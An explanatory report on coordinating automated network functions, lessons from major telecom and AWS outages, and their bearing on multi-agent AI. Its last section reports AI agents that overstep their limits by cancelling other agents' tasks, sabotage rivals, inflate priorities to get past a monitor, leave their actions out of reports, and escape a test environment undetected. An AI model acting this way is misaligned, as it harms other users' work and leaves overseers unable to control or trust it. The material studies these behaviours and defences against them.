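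Suppose the map is missing the link from loop B to loop A's indicator. Both loops are in the group of four, and B's change harms that indicator. The map shows only A as a possible cause in that window, so the verifier undoes A's change. The indicator doesn't recover, B's harmful change stays in place, and the network may have lost an improvement. If the verifier detects this, it may need up to three more windows, or 45 minutes, to test the other members of the group. Otherwise, it can repeat the mistake 32 times a day.

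Grouping relies on the map being right that loops sharing a window are independent. Missed links occur only between loops that the map treats as independent, which includes all 12 pairs that share a window, so any of these pairs could have a missed link. If each loop has its own window, a missed link doesn't affect attribution as long as each effect appears and settles within that window.

*Optimistic concurrency control in self-organizing networks using automatic coordination and verification* (2016) proposes adjusting the strictness of coordination while the network runs. The coordinator lets functions run more freely in parallel when verification finds few problems, and becomes stricter when verification finds more. This is useful when the map is incomplete, because the coordinator can respond to harm without knowing which link is missing. However, verification becomes less reliable as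 more changes run in parallel.

### ORACLE's record of predictions and results

When applications come from competing vendors, the vendors may disagree about whose change caused the damage. Wadud and colleagues describe ORACLE, a system by Armstrong that keeps a common record of decisions by rApps. The system records each proposal and its predicted effect on the indicators in a permissioned ledger, a shared database that only approved parties can write to. A program on the ledger applies a published decision rule, and the system later links the decision to the observed result.

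The prototype had four validators, the computers that check and confirm entries. It processed 932 decisions from 257 simulated conflict scenarios, with a mean delay of 15.4 seconds. That delay is short compared with a 15-minute observation window, but at least 15 times too long for an xApp, which has to act within a second. An operator that all the vendors trust could keep the same information in an ordinary database, probably with much less delay. The ledger is useful mainly if the vendors don't want any single party to control the record.

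ORACLE's record of predictions and results would expose a vendor whose forecasts are consistently too optimistic, but ORACLE doesn't detect conflicts or guarantee that predictions are accurate. TACIT, another system from Armstrong's group, also compares predictions with results. Its rApps vote on one another's proposals, and each vote's weight depends on a reputation that changes with observed results. In a simulation with 19 cells and seven rApps, this weighting reduced the influence of a failing rApp. Both systems depend on attributing each result to the right change. If two changes overlap, the result recorded for one may have been caused by the other, and an rApp can lose reputation for damage it didn't cause.

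### Most research stops before verification

Wadud and colleagues find that most research covers detection and resolution, while enforcement, verification and governance get less attention. Their tables list each of the 106 papers under only one stage.

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Avoiding conflicts by design | 15 |
| Modelling the links | 10 |
| Detecting conflicts in operation | 11 |
| Resolving them | 38 |
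| Enforcing the decision | 4 |
| Verifying results and finding causes | 5 |
| Governance | 9 |
| Related work outside these stages | 14 |

The counts clearly support the finding for resolution. Detection has only two more papers than governance, although many papers listed under other stages also include a detector. Of the five papers on verification, four used simulation and one was purely conceptual.

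The survey's count for verification is too low, because its references include none of the SON verification work from Munich and Nokia. Adding the six works discussed above would bring the total to 11, still less than a third of the number on resolution. The survey also found no study that took an implicit conflict from detection to confirmed recovery on a physical testbed. This is a serious gap, because operators can deal with implicit conflicts only after damage appears.

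### What a reversal can't restore

Undoing a change can cause a new problem if other settings have changed in the meantime. Suppose the hysteresis is 2.5 dB and both offsets are 2 dB. This is safe because the offsets add up to 4 dB, which is less than twice the hysteresis (5 dB). Handover optimization then raises the hysteresis to 3 dB, and load balancing raises one offset to 3.5 dB. This is still safe, because 5.5 is less than 6. If a verifier now returns the hysteresis to 2.5 dB, phones can start to bounce between cells, because 5.5 is more than 5. A verifier should therefore check an undo action against current settings, just like any other change.

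The function may also repeat the change in its next cycle, unless a waiting period prevents it. Wadud and colleagues list such waiting periods and restoring saved configurations among the problems that need more work. A function that learns may also have learned from what happened before the change was undone. Restoring the network's settings doesn't reverse that learning, which requires a saved earlier version of the function's policy.

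When undoing a change takes several steps, their order has to be safe. For example, the network has to switch a cell back on before it moves users back to it. Wadud and colleagues describe a method by Hou and Yang that checks the order of a plan's steps before execution. In 144 test plans, it left 87 to 89% of the pairs of actions free to run in any order, so a safe plan doesn't have to run every step one at a time. Automatic repair can still fail, as it did in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS).

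Some effects of a change are permanent. Reversing the change can stop further dropped calls, but it can't reconnect an emergency call that failed ten minutes earlier. Deleted data may also be impossible to recover. *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, by Weber, Wada and colleagues, gives the example of an administrator who accidentally deletes a virtual disk in a cloud system and loses everything on it. Checking the result afterwards doesn't protect against such a mistake. The operator can require approval before the deletion, or make it reversible for a time by hiding the disk first and erasing it a week later.

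## What recorded outages show

There appears to be no public incident report of an outage caused by a conflict between SON functions. But automatic systems have caused or prolonged several large outages, and companies, regulators and a parliament have published detailed accounts of them. In some of these outages, copies of the same automation acted in the wrong order, and in others, many safeguards reacted at once and did more damage than the original fault.

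### Why SON conflicts are missing from outage records

National regulators in Europe send summaries of major telecom incidents to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) counts 188 incidents for that year, 178 of them outages. The most frequent technical causes were cable cuts (41 incidents), faulty software changes or updates (29) and software bugs (23). Faulty changes accounted for about 520 million lost user hours (users affected multiplied by hours), or 30% of the year's total. ENISA publishes the data in anonymous form, so outsiders can't check how causes were assigned. If a conflict between two SON functions brought down part of a network, the incident would probably appear under software bugs or faulty changes.

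Small incidents don't reach these records. According to the *June 15, 2020 T-Mobile Network Outage Report* (2020) by the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, a mobile operator generally has to report a disruption that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects 900,000 user minutes, which is equivalent to 30,000 users for half an hour. A cell with 300 users would have to be out of service for 50 hours to reach that total. A separate rule covers disruptions that could affect an emergency call centre. The FCC presumes operators' reports confidential and publishes its own findings on only a few very large cases.

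SON conflicts also tend to cause milder harm. A handover offset has a limited range, so a bad value makes phones switch cells in the wrong place, and a phone that loses its link can usually reconnect within seconds. The extra link failures in the 2011 simulation by Lobinger and colleagues would have made service unreliable for customers, but most of their calls would have gone through. Energy saving could do more damage because it can switch off a cell, though the effect would normally stay local.

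Measurements in live networks support this. In *An In-Depth Look into 5G ON-OFF Loops in the Wild*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that phones repeatedly lost and regained 5G because networks used inconsistent conditions for turning it on and off. They identified three types of loop and traced them to inconsistent policies in networks and phones and to improper use of certain frequency channels. Peng (2016) reported persistent loops between cells, caused by misconfigurations and conflicting policies. These loops continue even if the phone's position and signal stay the same, unlike an ordinary ping-pong. Peng also mentions a failure without a loop, in which a phone settles on 2G or 3G although 4G is available.

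These conflicts are between switching rules rather than between functions that tune the rules, but they suggest what a SON conflict would look like to a customer. The connection would be slower or less steady, and the customer would have no reason to call it an outage.

### How Amazon's automation deleted a live address list

AWS rents computing and storage to other companies. On 19 and 20 October 2025, its Northern Virginia region had an outage that lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes three overlapping stages. All times are Pacific.

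| What failed | Start | End | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to the DynamoDB database | 11:48 PM | 2:40 AM | Engineers restored the address records |
| Starting new virtual servers | 11:48 PM | 1:50 PM | Engineers limited incoming work and cleared backlogs |
| Some network load balancers | 5:30 AM | 2:09 PM | Engineers switched off automatic failover at 9:36 AM |

Many AWS services depend on DynamoDB. To connect to it, software looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the network addresses of load balancers. The load balancers spread requests over many servers.

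Two automatic components keep the addresses up to date. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly produces a new plan, which lists load balancers with a weight for each. An Enactor then applies the plan to every endpoint, or name through which software can reach the service. AWS ran three Enactors independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates could continue if one failed. Before starting, each Enactor checked once that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It made each update as an all-or-nothing transaction, so an endpoint could never end up with a mixture of two plans.

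The failure needed two of the Enactors, here called A and B. The plan numbers are invented:

1. Enactor A confirms that plan 100 is newer than the plan in force and starts to apply it. Unusually long delays force it to retry several endpoints.
2. The Planner meanwhile produces many newer plans.
3. Enactor B picks up plan 150 and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
4. B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 150.
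5. At the same time, A reaches the main regional endpoint and replaces plan 150 with plan 100. Its check is out of date by now, so it doesn't prevent this.
6. B's clean-up deletes plan 100, which has just become the live plan. The endpoint has no addresses left.

From 11:48 PM, software could no longer find the database through this endpoint. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented all three copies of the Enactor from applying another plan. Engineers identified the DNS records as the source of the outage at 12:38 AM and had restored all of them by 2:25 AM.

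The three Enactors had the same goal of keeping every endpoint on the latest plan. Most of the conflict tests described earlier check for differences in behaviour or targets, so they would have found nothing wrong. A dwell time would only have delayed the damage, because Enactor A was retrying an old plan rather than calculating a new one from current data.

The transaction prevented mixed updates but not late ones. A common solution is to repeat the comparison inside the transaction, so that the update fails if a newer plan is already in force. Enactor A's attempt to replace plan 150 with plan 100 would then have failed. The clean-up could also have checked whether a plan was in use before deleting it. With that check alone, the endpoint would have had outdated addresses until the next update, but most of them would probably still have worked. AWS says it will fix the fault and add protections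 against incorrect plans, but it does not describe those protections.

### Recovery work that expired in its own queue

EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, didn't recover when the database was restored. A component called DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each physical server it manages, and must complete a check with that server every few minutes to keep the lease. The check depends on DynamoDB, so leases gradually ran out during the first stage. Virtual servers already running continued to work, but a physical server without a lease couldn't take new ones.

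At 2:25 AM, the manager began to re-establish leases across the whole fleet. It had so many leases to process that attempts timed out before it could complete them, which added more attempts to the queue. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse".

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a queue can stop making progress. Suppose 5,000 servers need a lease, the manager can process 100 requests a minute, and a request expires after 10 minutes. The manager completes the first 1,000 in time. The other 4,000 expire, and 4,000 new requests join the queue behind them. If the manager must still process the expired requests, that takes 40 minutes, and the new ones expire before it finishes. Admitting only 1,000 requests at a time would give every server a lease within 50 minutes.

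AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several measures, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 AM and restarted some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 AM, every physical server had a lease. The backlog then moved to Network Manager, which sends new virtual servers the configuration they need to communicate. Network Manager didn't return to normal speed until 10:36 AM.

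### Health checks that removed working servers

The network backlog led to the third stage. AWS's network load balancers automatically check each machine's health and take it out of service if it seems unhealthy. New virtual servers were going into service before their network configuration had arrived, so some healthy machines failed their checks. A machine that failed one check returned to service when it passed the next.

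This switching back and forth overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered automatic failover, which took more capacity out of service. Customers got connection errors where the remaining capacity was too small. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM, engineers switched off automatic failover. All the healthy machines then came back into service, and the errors stopped. Engineers switched failover back on at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered.

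This stage comes closest to a conflict between SON functions. One automation put servers into service and another removed them, and they affected each other through a delay in a third system. Both needed working capacity, but the health check could not distinguish a broken server from one waiting for its configuration. A longer wait before the first check would have helped if the delay had been predictable, but that night the delay grew with the backlog.

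Other automations also removed machines when they were hard to replace. After failed health checks, automation terminated some servers behind Lambda, which runs customers' programs, while EC2 was still having trouble starting new ones. Redshift, a data-analysis service, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired. The replacements couldn't start, and the affected databases stayed unavailable. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 AM on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the main outage had ended.

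AWS announced these remedies:

- It switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the fault and added protections.
- It is adding "velocity control" to network load balancers, a cap on how much capacity one of them can remove when failed health checks cause a failover.
- It is building tests that exercise the recovery of leases, to supplement its existing tests at large scale.
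- It will limit incoming work in the system that distributes network configurations according to the length of the queue.

The cap on removals is especially useful because it works even if nobody knows why the checks are failing. Suppose a load balancer has 20 servers and may remove at most four in ten minutes. If a faulty check wrongly fails all 20, 16 stay in service while engineers investigate. If all 20 are broken, the cap does little harm, because there are no working servers to take over. The cap does the most harm when only some of the servers are broken. With 10 broken, six would continue to receive requests that they can't answer.

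### T-Mobile, June 2020

The telecom outages all began when people changed a network, and automatic reactions then made the outages much larger. At T-Mobile in the US, staff were installing new routers in the southeast. The network's routers send traffic along the route whose links have the lowest total weight. The staff mistakenly gave low weights to the links of a router that wasn't designed to carry call signalling. The error had no effect while the normal route worked.

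At 12:33 PM Eastern time on 15 June 2020, a fibre link failed. The network automatically rerouted traffic to a router that couldn't pass it on, and the Atlanta area lost its connection. The link recovered on its own after 12 minutes, but the outage lasted until 12:46 AM the next day.

The reason was registration, the step in which a phone identifies itself to the network before it can make calls. Phones in Atlanta tried to register again over Wi-Fi. The system should have sent them to another registration node, but a software error made it keep sending each phone to the node that phone had last used, which was unavailable. The repeated attempts congested the system. When the link came back, phones tried to register over 4G instead, which added to the congestion.

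Engineers thought the link was still causing the trouble and shut it down, which recreated the original failure. They realized their mistake almost immediately, but their remote management tools depended on the path they had just disabled. It took an hour to get access to the equipment on site and restore the link.

Overload controls then spread the problem by transferring excess signalling to registration nodes in other regions. Around 3 PM, registrations began to fail nationwide. Phones that couldn't register fell back to the older 2G and 3G networks and congested those as well. When calls there failed, the nodes that route them kept resources reserved for calls that had already ended. Emergency calls didn't require registration, but many failed too because they used the same nodes.

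The FCC estimates that at least 41% of calls failed, including 23,621 of the 134,874 emergency calls that reached the network. T-Mobile reported that completed calls fell only 18% from the previous Monday. Both figures can be right, because a customer who gets through on the third attempt adds two failed calls and one completed call.

To end the outage, T-Mobile reduced the number of retries, added registration nodes, switched off the overload controls and restarted some of the nodes that choose call routes. It later corrected the link weights and the software error, created a separate channel for managing the affected router, and lowered the limit on registration retries from four to two. If these retries come on top of a first attempt, a phone that fails every time makes three attempts instead of five, which cuts the load from that phone by 40%.

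### AT&T, February 2024

A safeguard directly shut down AT&T's service. According to the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), an employee put misconfigured equipment into service at 2:42 AM Central time during routine maintenance. AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration first, but nobody did. Downstream equipment lacked the controls to stop the error and passed it on. Three minutes later, the network went into "protect mode" to keep the fault from spreading, and disconnected every device.

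The outage affected more than 125 million devices. It blocked over 92 million voice calls and more than 25,000 calls to emergency centres. Protect mode may well have prevented damage to other systems, but customers lost all voice and 5G data service across the country. Three minutes is too short for people to diagnose a fault and judge whether such a shutdown is worthwhile, so an operator has to decide in advance how much of the network a safeguard may switch off.

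Engineers undid the change that caused the outage in close to two hours by removing the faulty equipment, but full recovery took at least 12 hours. Phones everywhere tried to register at the same time, far more than AT&T's systems could handle. The registration count returned to normal at 12:30 PM, but some calls continued to fail after that. AT&T restored the infrastructure of FirstNet, its service for emergency workers, by 5:00 AM, before it restored service to other customers.

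The FCC criticizes AT&T for configuring a protective shutdown without preparing for the registrations that would follow. It concludes that systems with more capacity would have shortened the outage. Another option is to spread out the registration attempts. If 125 million phones try to register within one minute, the network receives about 2 million requests a second. Over two hours, the average is about 17,000 a second. The last phones to register would wait two hours, which is much less than the 12 hours the outage lasted.

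Within 48 hours, AT&T searched its network for other equipment missing the same controls and added them. It also changed its procedures so that maintenance can't start without confirmation that the required reviews have taken place. In a notice after the report, the FCC (2024) reminded operators to prepare carefully for changes to working networks and listed best practices for planning and testing those changes.

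### Optus, November 2023

The outage at the Australian operator Optus was a purer case of simultaneous protection. Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*, part of a Senate inquiry, traces it to a scheduled software upgrade at an exchange run by Singtel, which owns Optus. During the upgrade, one link was unavailable and traffic moved to another with a different configuration. Many more routing addresses then spread through Optus's network. At 4:05 AM on 8 November 2023, they exceeded a preset safety limit on almost 90 routers, and each router disconnected itself.

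Cisco, the manufacturer, pointed out that every router had worked as configured. Optus had several layers of spare equipment, but the same event disconnected them all. The chief executive told the inquiry that the company hadn't identified this risk and its team didn't know about the failsafe. Staff had to restart about 100 devices at 14 sites. The restart began at 10:30 AM, and by 4 PM Optus had restored service for 99% of customers. The outage affected an estimated 10.2 million subscribers.

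Emergency calls failed in the Optus outage partly because the network didn't shut down completely. If an Australian phone can't find its own network, it can call the emergency number over a competitor's. Optus's 4G and 5G towers went off the air automatically, but parts of its 3G network stayed on even though they couldn't carry calls. According to a government review, phones near these 3G towers probably stayed with Optus instead of looking for another network. Similarly, in the AT&T outage, phones in emergency-only mode could reach help through another operator's tower but not through one of AT&T's.

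Optus first told the Senate that 229 emergency calls had failed, and later corrected this to at least 2,697. After its own investigation, the Australian regulator, ACMA, found that 2,145 people had been unable to reach the emergency service and that Optus had failed to make 369 welfare checks on people who had tried to call. ACMA counted people and Optus counted calls, so 2,145 and 2,697 don't necessarily conflict. ACMA's *Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage* (2024) reports penalties of more than A$12 million.

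The Australian Department of Infrastructure reports that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to test the emergency service from end to end every six months. Another is to make sure that operators can reach their management tools when the core of the network fails, which would have helped T-Mobile's engineers.

A later failure at Optus shows why emergency calls need separate tests. During an upgrade on 18 September 2025, a contractor shut down equipment without redirecting calls, after receiving incorrect instructions from Optus. RNZ (2025) reports that ordinary calls were rerouted automatically, while emergency calls failed for almost 14 hours, affecting 605 callers. Because most calls still connected, an indicator that combined all calls would have shown little change.

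The next table separates the human changes from the automatic reactions in the three nationwide outages.

| | T-Mobile, 2020 | AT&T, 2024 | Optus, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human change | Wrong link weights | Misconfigured equipment | Upgrade at a connected exchange |
| What turned it into a failure | A fibre link broke | Other equipment passed the error on | The alternative link had a different configuration |
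| Automatic reactions | Rerouting, repeated registration, transfer of overload | Protective shutdown, mass registration | Protective shutdown of almost 90 routers |
| Duration | 12 hours 13 minutes | At least 12 hours | About 12 hours |
| Scale | At least 41% of calls failed | More than 125 million devices | 10.2 million subscribers |
| Emergency service | 23,621 failed calls | More than 25,000 failed calls | 2,145 people without access |

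### Goals, timing and simultaneous protection

None of these outages was a conflict between optimizers with different goals, such as load balancing and handover optimization, where someone has to choose between the functions or find a compromise. The AWS Enactors only needed to apply their plans in the right order, and a rule that rejected old plans would have ensured this. The AWS health checks also failed mainly because of timing, since they tested servers that had not yet received their configuration.

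The main problem at Optus and AT&T was protective action on too large a scale. Optus's routers all applied the same rule to the same event, regardless of how many others were shutting down, but they didn't disturb one another. The phones trying to register at T-Mobile and AT&T and the leases at AWS behaved in much the same way. One retry is harmless and often useful, but millions at once can prevent a system from recovering.

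T-Mobile's overload controls fall between these categories. Each node protected itself by sending work elsewhere, so copies of one function harmed each other even though they had the same purpose. The base stations that Combes and colleagues modelled have a similar problem, because each disturbs its neighbours when it adjusts its power.

Spare equipment protects much less against a shared rule than against independent faults. Suppose a router shuts down wrongly on one day in 1,000. If three routers do so independently, all three will be down on only one day in a billion. If they have the same limit and receive the same data, all three will shut down together on one day in 1,000, and adding a fourth identical router won't change that. Giving the routers different limits would help in a case like Optus's, as long as the hardware can handle the higher ones. The number of routing addresses doesn't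 depend on how many routers remain, so those with higher limits could stay in service. Different limits would help less against overload, because each router that drops out leaves more traffic for the rest.

These cases can't show which kind of failure is most common. Regulators investigate very large outages, and a safeguard that acts everywhere at once can easily cause one. Conflicts over goals may be much more frequent but do too little damage each time to be reported.

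The table describes the mechanism of each failure. The warning signs are inferences from how the failure developed, and the safeguards include both the companies' remedies and measures that follow from the mechanism.

| Mechanism | Where it occurred | Warning sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with different goals change the same behaviour | SON simulations and tests, but no recorded outage | A setting keeps moving back and forth, or one function keeps missing its target | A coordinator with clear priorities |
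| A component acts on an old check | AWS Enactors | An update takes far longer than usual while newer plans accumulate | Repeat the check at the moment of writing, and never delete a plan in use |
| Retries overload the recovery | AWS leases, phones at T-Mobile and AT&T | Requests expire faster than the system completes them | Admit work in batches, limit retries and spread them over time |
| Health checks remove working capacity | AWS load balancers | Machines alternate between healthy and failed | Cap how much capacity automation may remove |
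| A safeguard shuts down too much at once | Optus routers, AT&T's protect mode | Many devices approach the same limit together | Limit the share of the network that may shut down, and vary the limits where possible |
| Overload moves to healthy regions | T-Mobile registration nodes | Load rises in regions that have no fault | Contain overload within its region |
| The fault disables the means of repair | AWS Enactors, T-Mobile's management tools | Repair tools depend on the system they are meant to repair | A separate management channel and a tested manual procedure |

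## Which practices carry over to AI agents outside telecoms

Caps on removals and limits on retries don't depend on radio physics, so a company could apply them to AI agents that write code, manage servers or spend money. People disagree about how much that would help.

One side argues that the danger comes from how controllers are arranged, so it makes little difference whether a controller is a ten-line rule or a language model. Natanzi and Tang argue that, even beyond a single cell, wherever controllers with opposed goals share a resource and see the results late, someone has to enforce coordination at the point where actions reach that resource. SiliconANGLE's *well behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) makes a similar case for company software, with an example in which one agent adds capacity, another removes it and the first adds it again, while every log shows reasonable behaviour.

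The other side points out that a language-model agent, unlike a handover optimizer, can take actions nobody listed, persuade another agent, report selectively, or join with others against a third party. It may also have a different owner from the agent it disturbs. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that advanced AI brings fundamentally different phenomena that need new remedies. Still, for feedback loops they suggest measures a network engineer would recognize, such as enforced pauses, a return to earlier strategies when behaviour leaves set limits, and limits on the size and frequency of learning updates.

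### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among agents by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to reach it. In one of their tests, two language models were trained on different national rules for letting an emergency vehicle pass. One learned to pull over to the right and the other to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The AWS Enactors' failure was also miscoordination, because they shared a goal.

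In a conflict, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for one of them without being worse for another. The engineers use the word more broadly. In the 2011 simulation, no other arrangement was better than the uncoordinated pair for both load balancing and handover optimization, so by this definition the result shows a trade-off and doesn't establish a conflict. A coordinator can resolve a conflict by improving the result for one function without harming the other, but in a trade-off it can only improve one at the other's expense.

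Collusion is unwanted cooperation that generally harms someone else. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, where adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two sellers. Collusion has no obvious counterpart among SON functions, since a load balancer has no channel for making a deal with a handover optimizer.

Hammond's group expects miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents also pursue their own goals more effectively.

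### Four experiments with shared resources

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 268 cases in which a running task holds something that a new task needs, such as a network port, disk space or a meeting room. An agent received the new task and enough privileges to stop the running task. In 44.5% of runs across 17 models and three coding tools, the agent completed its own task and the running task failed. The rate ranged from 25.2% to 61.2% depending on the model and tool.

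Failure to notice the conflict explains only some of this interference. Agents explicitly recognized the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in 68.5% of those they deliberately interfered. Even when agents were told to avoid affecting existing work, the takeover rate was still 38.2%. These rates should be much lower in ordinary use, because every test case was designed to contain a conflict and the agents could act without asking for approval.

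Two tasks that need the same resource are in direct conflict in the network sense, but this experiment had no feedback loop. The old task was an ordinary program or an existing reservation that didn't respond, so a single command usually resolved the conflict.

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, came closer to two active optimizers. Two agents each prepared a software release on shared machines. Their instructions assigned them one release each, but their accounts could cancel the other's jobs too. Under competitive pay, an agent's reward was

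reward = 50 + (own score − rival's score)/2

Cancelling a job could lower the rival's score from 100 to 0, which was worth 50 points. Kanchi varied the reward, whether a list of possible actions included actions against the rival, and whether the list stated their consequences. The table shows the number of episodes, out of 52, in which an agent acted on its rival's release. Agents had the tools to do so in every row.

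| Pay | Action against rival | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result only | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result only | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result only | Listed with consequence | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed with consequence | 18 | 52 | 48 |

In a second environment, two agents each had to resolve a security incident before a deadline, and both needed the same escalation slot. The newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 episodes across the two environments. In at least 20 of those episodes, though, the action was not on the list, and older models hardly ever interfered in that condition either.

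Kanchi then added a monitor that refused any action on a resource outside the agent's assignment. Without the monitor, the other agent missed an achievable deadline in 15 of 40 episodes with Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 with DeepSeek. With the monitor, this never happened with either model.

The shared machines and opposed rewards resemble conditions in a telecom network, but the harm arises differently. A load balancer disrupts handovers as a side effect of balancing load. Kanchi's competitive formula rewards an agent for its rival's loss, and a company can avoid that by choosing another formula.

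Cooperation can also do harm. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two agents separate coding tasks and no shared reward. One agent needed a change to a file that the other owned. Such requests had to go through a reviewer, who became unavailable. In 58.8% of runs, the file's owner made at least one unreviewed change as a favor. In some tasks, the obvious change would break an absent team's software. On those tasks, 43.7% of the favors broke it, although a safe alternative always existed.

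The damage to the absent team resembles an implicit conflict, because it came through a dependency the agents hadn't been told about. The favor has no counterpart among SON functions. It is only loosely collusion, since the agents worked in an open channel and had no incentive to harm anyone.

Ordinary programming comes closest to the network pattern. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents added compatible features to overlapping code. They succeeded 25% of the time, a rate around 50% lower than that of a single agent building both features. The agents used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which have since been replaced by newer models. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) studies failures caused by stale information. Each agent's change works alone and the two changes merge without a text conflict, but the combined program fails its tests. This is miscoordination, because the agents have compatible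 goals but, as with loop delay, each acts on a state that the other has already changed.

In a real incident in 2026, agents cooperated on a much larger scale. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that 1,200 agents were involved and that they handed work on to later generations of agents, which ran undetected for weeks. Priorities and waiting times would not have helped, because they settle disputes between agents and these agents were cooperating.

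These results count against the view that structure alone causes conflicts between agents. The models in each row of Kanchi's table behave very differently under the same arrangement, and a line in a list of actions can matter more than the permissions. There is more support for structural remedies. Kanchi's monitor did not use any agent's reasoning, and it stopped direct interference by all three models tested with it.

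### Listing what an agent can change

A network function has a short, known list of settings, but an AI agent with access to a command line doesn't. The nearest equivalent is its account's permissions, which are usually much broader than its task requires. Kanchi explains that companies grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while assignments can change every hour. The practice therefore carries over only if someone writes a list of permissions for each task and software enforces it.

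An instruction may be enough when the agent can obey it and still do its assigned task. In one version of the favor experiment, Choudhury and colleagues told agents to edit only what their own tasks required. Favors fell from 86% of tasks to none, and the owners still completed their own work. The similar request in ClashBench had much less effect, probably because obeying it often meant giving up the assigned task.

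It also matters which agent the rule restricts. When Choudhury's team told agents to send requests only to the reviewer, they stopped sending them directly to owners. But the owners could still read the requests in the shared channel, and they made the changes anyway on 61% of tasks. The rule that worked restricted the agent making the change, though it left an agent that needed someone else's file stuck until the reviewer returned.

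### Declaring effects in advance

An arbiter in a network can rely on a declaration that covers the whole change. A declared quota of resource blocks usually does, but it can fall short, as it did when two xApps overwrote each other's settings in Li and colleagues' live test.

*OpenKedge* (2026) applies the same idea to people, AI agents and older software that act on shared systems. Each proposes a change, and the system resolves conflicts between proposals before anything runs. Two proposals conflict if they make incompatible demands on overlapping resources. The system can compare only the effects it has identified. For example, an agent that edits a shared function can name the file, but it may not know which programs rely on the old behaviour.

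*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) plans separate areas of work for several agents and an order for merging the results. According to the paper, such a schedule helps only if the declared areas are accurate and the agents keep to them. General agents don't reliably meet either condition. However, a software team can merge two changes in a copy of the program and run its tests before release, while a mobile operator has to trust a simulation of the surrounding cells and users. For code, testing the merged changes is often a better safeguard than relying on declared areas.

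### Priorities

A fixed ranking works if the agents can't alter it. In Kanchi's incident queue, the slot went to the incident with the highest severity, and each agent could change its own incident's severity. The monitor allowed these changes because the incident belonged to the agent. A second defence, a smaller language model that judged each action in advance, also allowed them. In 240 episodes, each run with one of the two defences, Kanchi counted five exaggerated severities, one of which made the other agent miss its deadline.

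This is another form of the false utility report. Five cases is a small number, but Kanchi didn't test agents that deliberately look for ways around the defence. As in a network, someone other than the agent should set the priority, or check it against evidence the agent doesn't control. When agents belong to different companies, there may be nobody with authority to rank one agent's work above another's.

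### Dwell times and locks

A dwell time works only where agents change a setting repeatedly and someone can measure the loop delay. The number of servers in use normally meets both conditions, as do many prices and advertising bids. A dwell time doesn't help with deleting a file, because the first action does all the damage. Code is also a poor fit, because a failed test appears within minutes but a security flaw may stay hidden for years.

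Locks can help coding agents if the agents also learn what happened while they waited. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) studied leases, which reserve a piece of work for one agent. Advisory leases, which agents can ignore, didn't stop agents from repeating work that others had already done, but leases combined with a shared record of the work did.

### Rate caps

A cap on changes carries over more easily than most of the other practices because it requires no knowledge of an agent's reasoning. It works in a network when damage grows with the number or size of the changes. Many actions on servers and budgets meet this condition, but publishing a password doesn't, because doing it once can cause all the damage.

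*SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look after running services, sends every change through a layer that checks the change's target and enforces limits on each call. It also gives every agent a fixed number of turns, so a flood of alarms doesn't give agents more turns. Commercial practice is less consistent. AWS guidance lists the lack of budget limits for individual agents as a common problem and runaway loops as a main cause of excess cost.

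A limit on each agent doesn't limit the total, because software is easy to copy. At ten actions an hour each, 1,200 agents could take 12,000. Copies may also make the same choice at the same moment. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) studies agents that decide separately whether to use a resource with room for *C* of *N* agents. As a baseline, it uses agents that each go with probability *C*/*N*, independently of the others. With three agents and one place, the probability of overload is

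3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27, or 25.9%

If the three were identical copies that always made the same choice, they would all go one time in three, and the risk would rise to 33.3%. With four agents and two places, the risk would rise from 31.25% to 50%. A limit at the resource prevents both kinds of overload, because it admits only as many agents as there are places. The paper concludes that language-model reasoning alone is insufficient for safety-critical allocation, which is a good reason to put the limit in ordinary software.

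### Rollback

To undo a change, an operator has to know that something went wrong and have an earlier state to return to. Networks can save old settings, so they have such a state. Code and cloud configurations usually do too, but payments and sent messages often don't.

The platform has to keep the log itself, because an agent may leave the relevant step out of its own report. Xie and colleagues audited the final messages from successful takeovers and found that 31.9% mentioned neither the conflict nor the agent's action against the other task.

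The log should also include the reason for each change. As SiliconANGLE points out, an agent that sees another agent's action can't reliably tell whether it was a mistake or a decision. An agent trying to correct a mistake may therefore reverse a deliberate change and restart the dispute.

### One accountable owner

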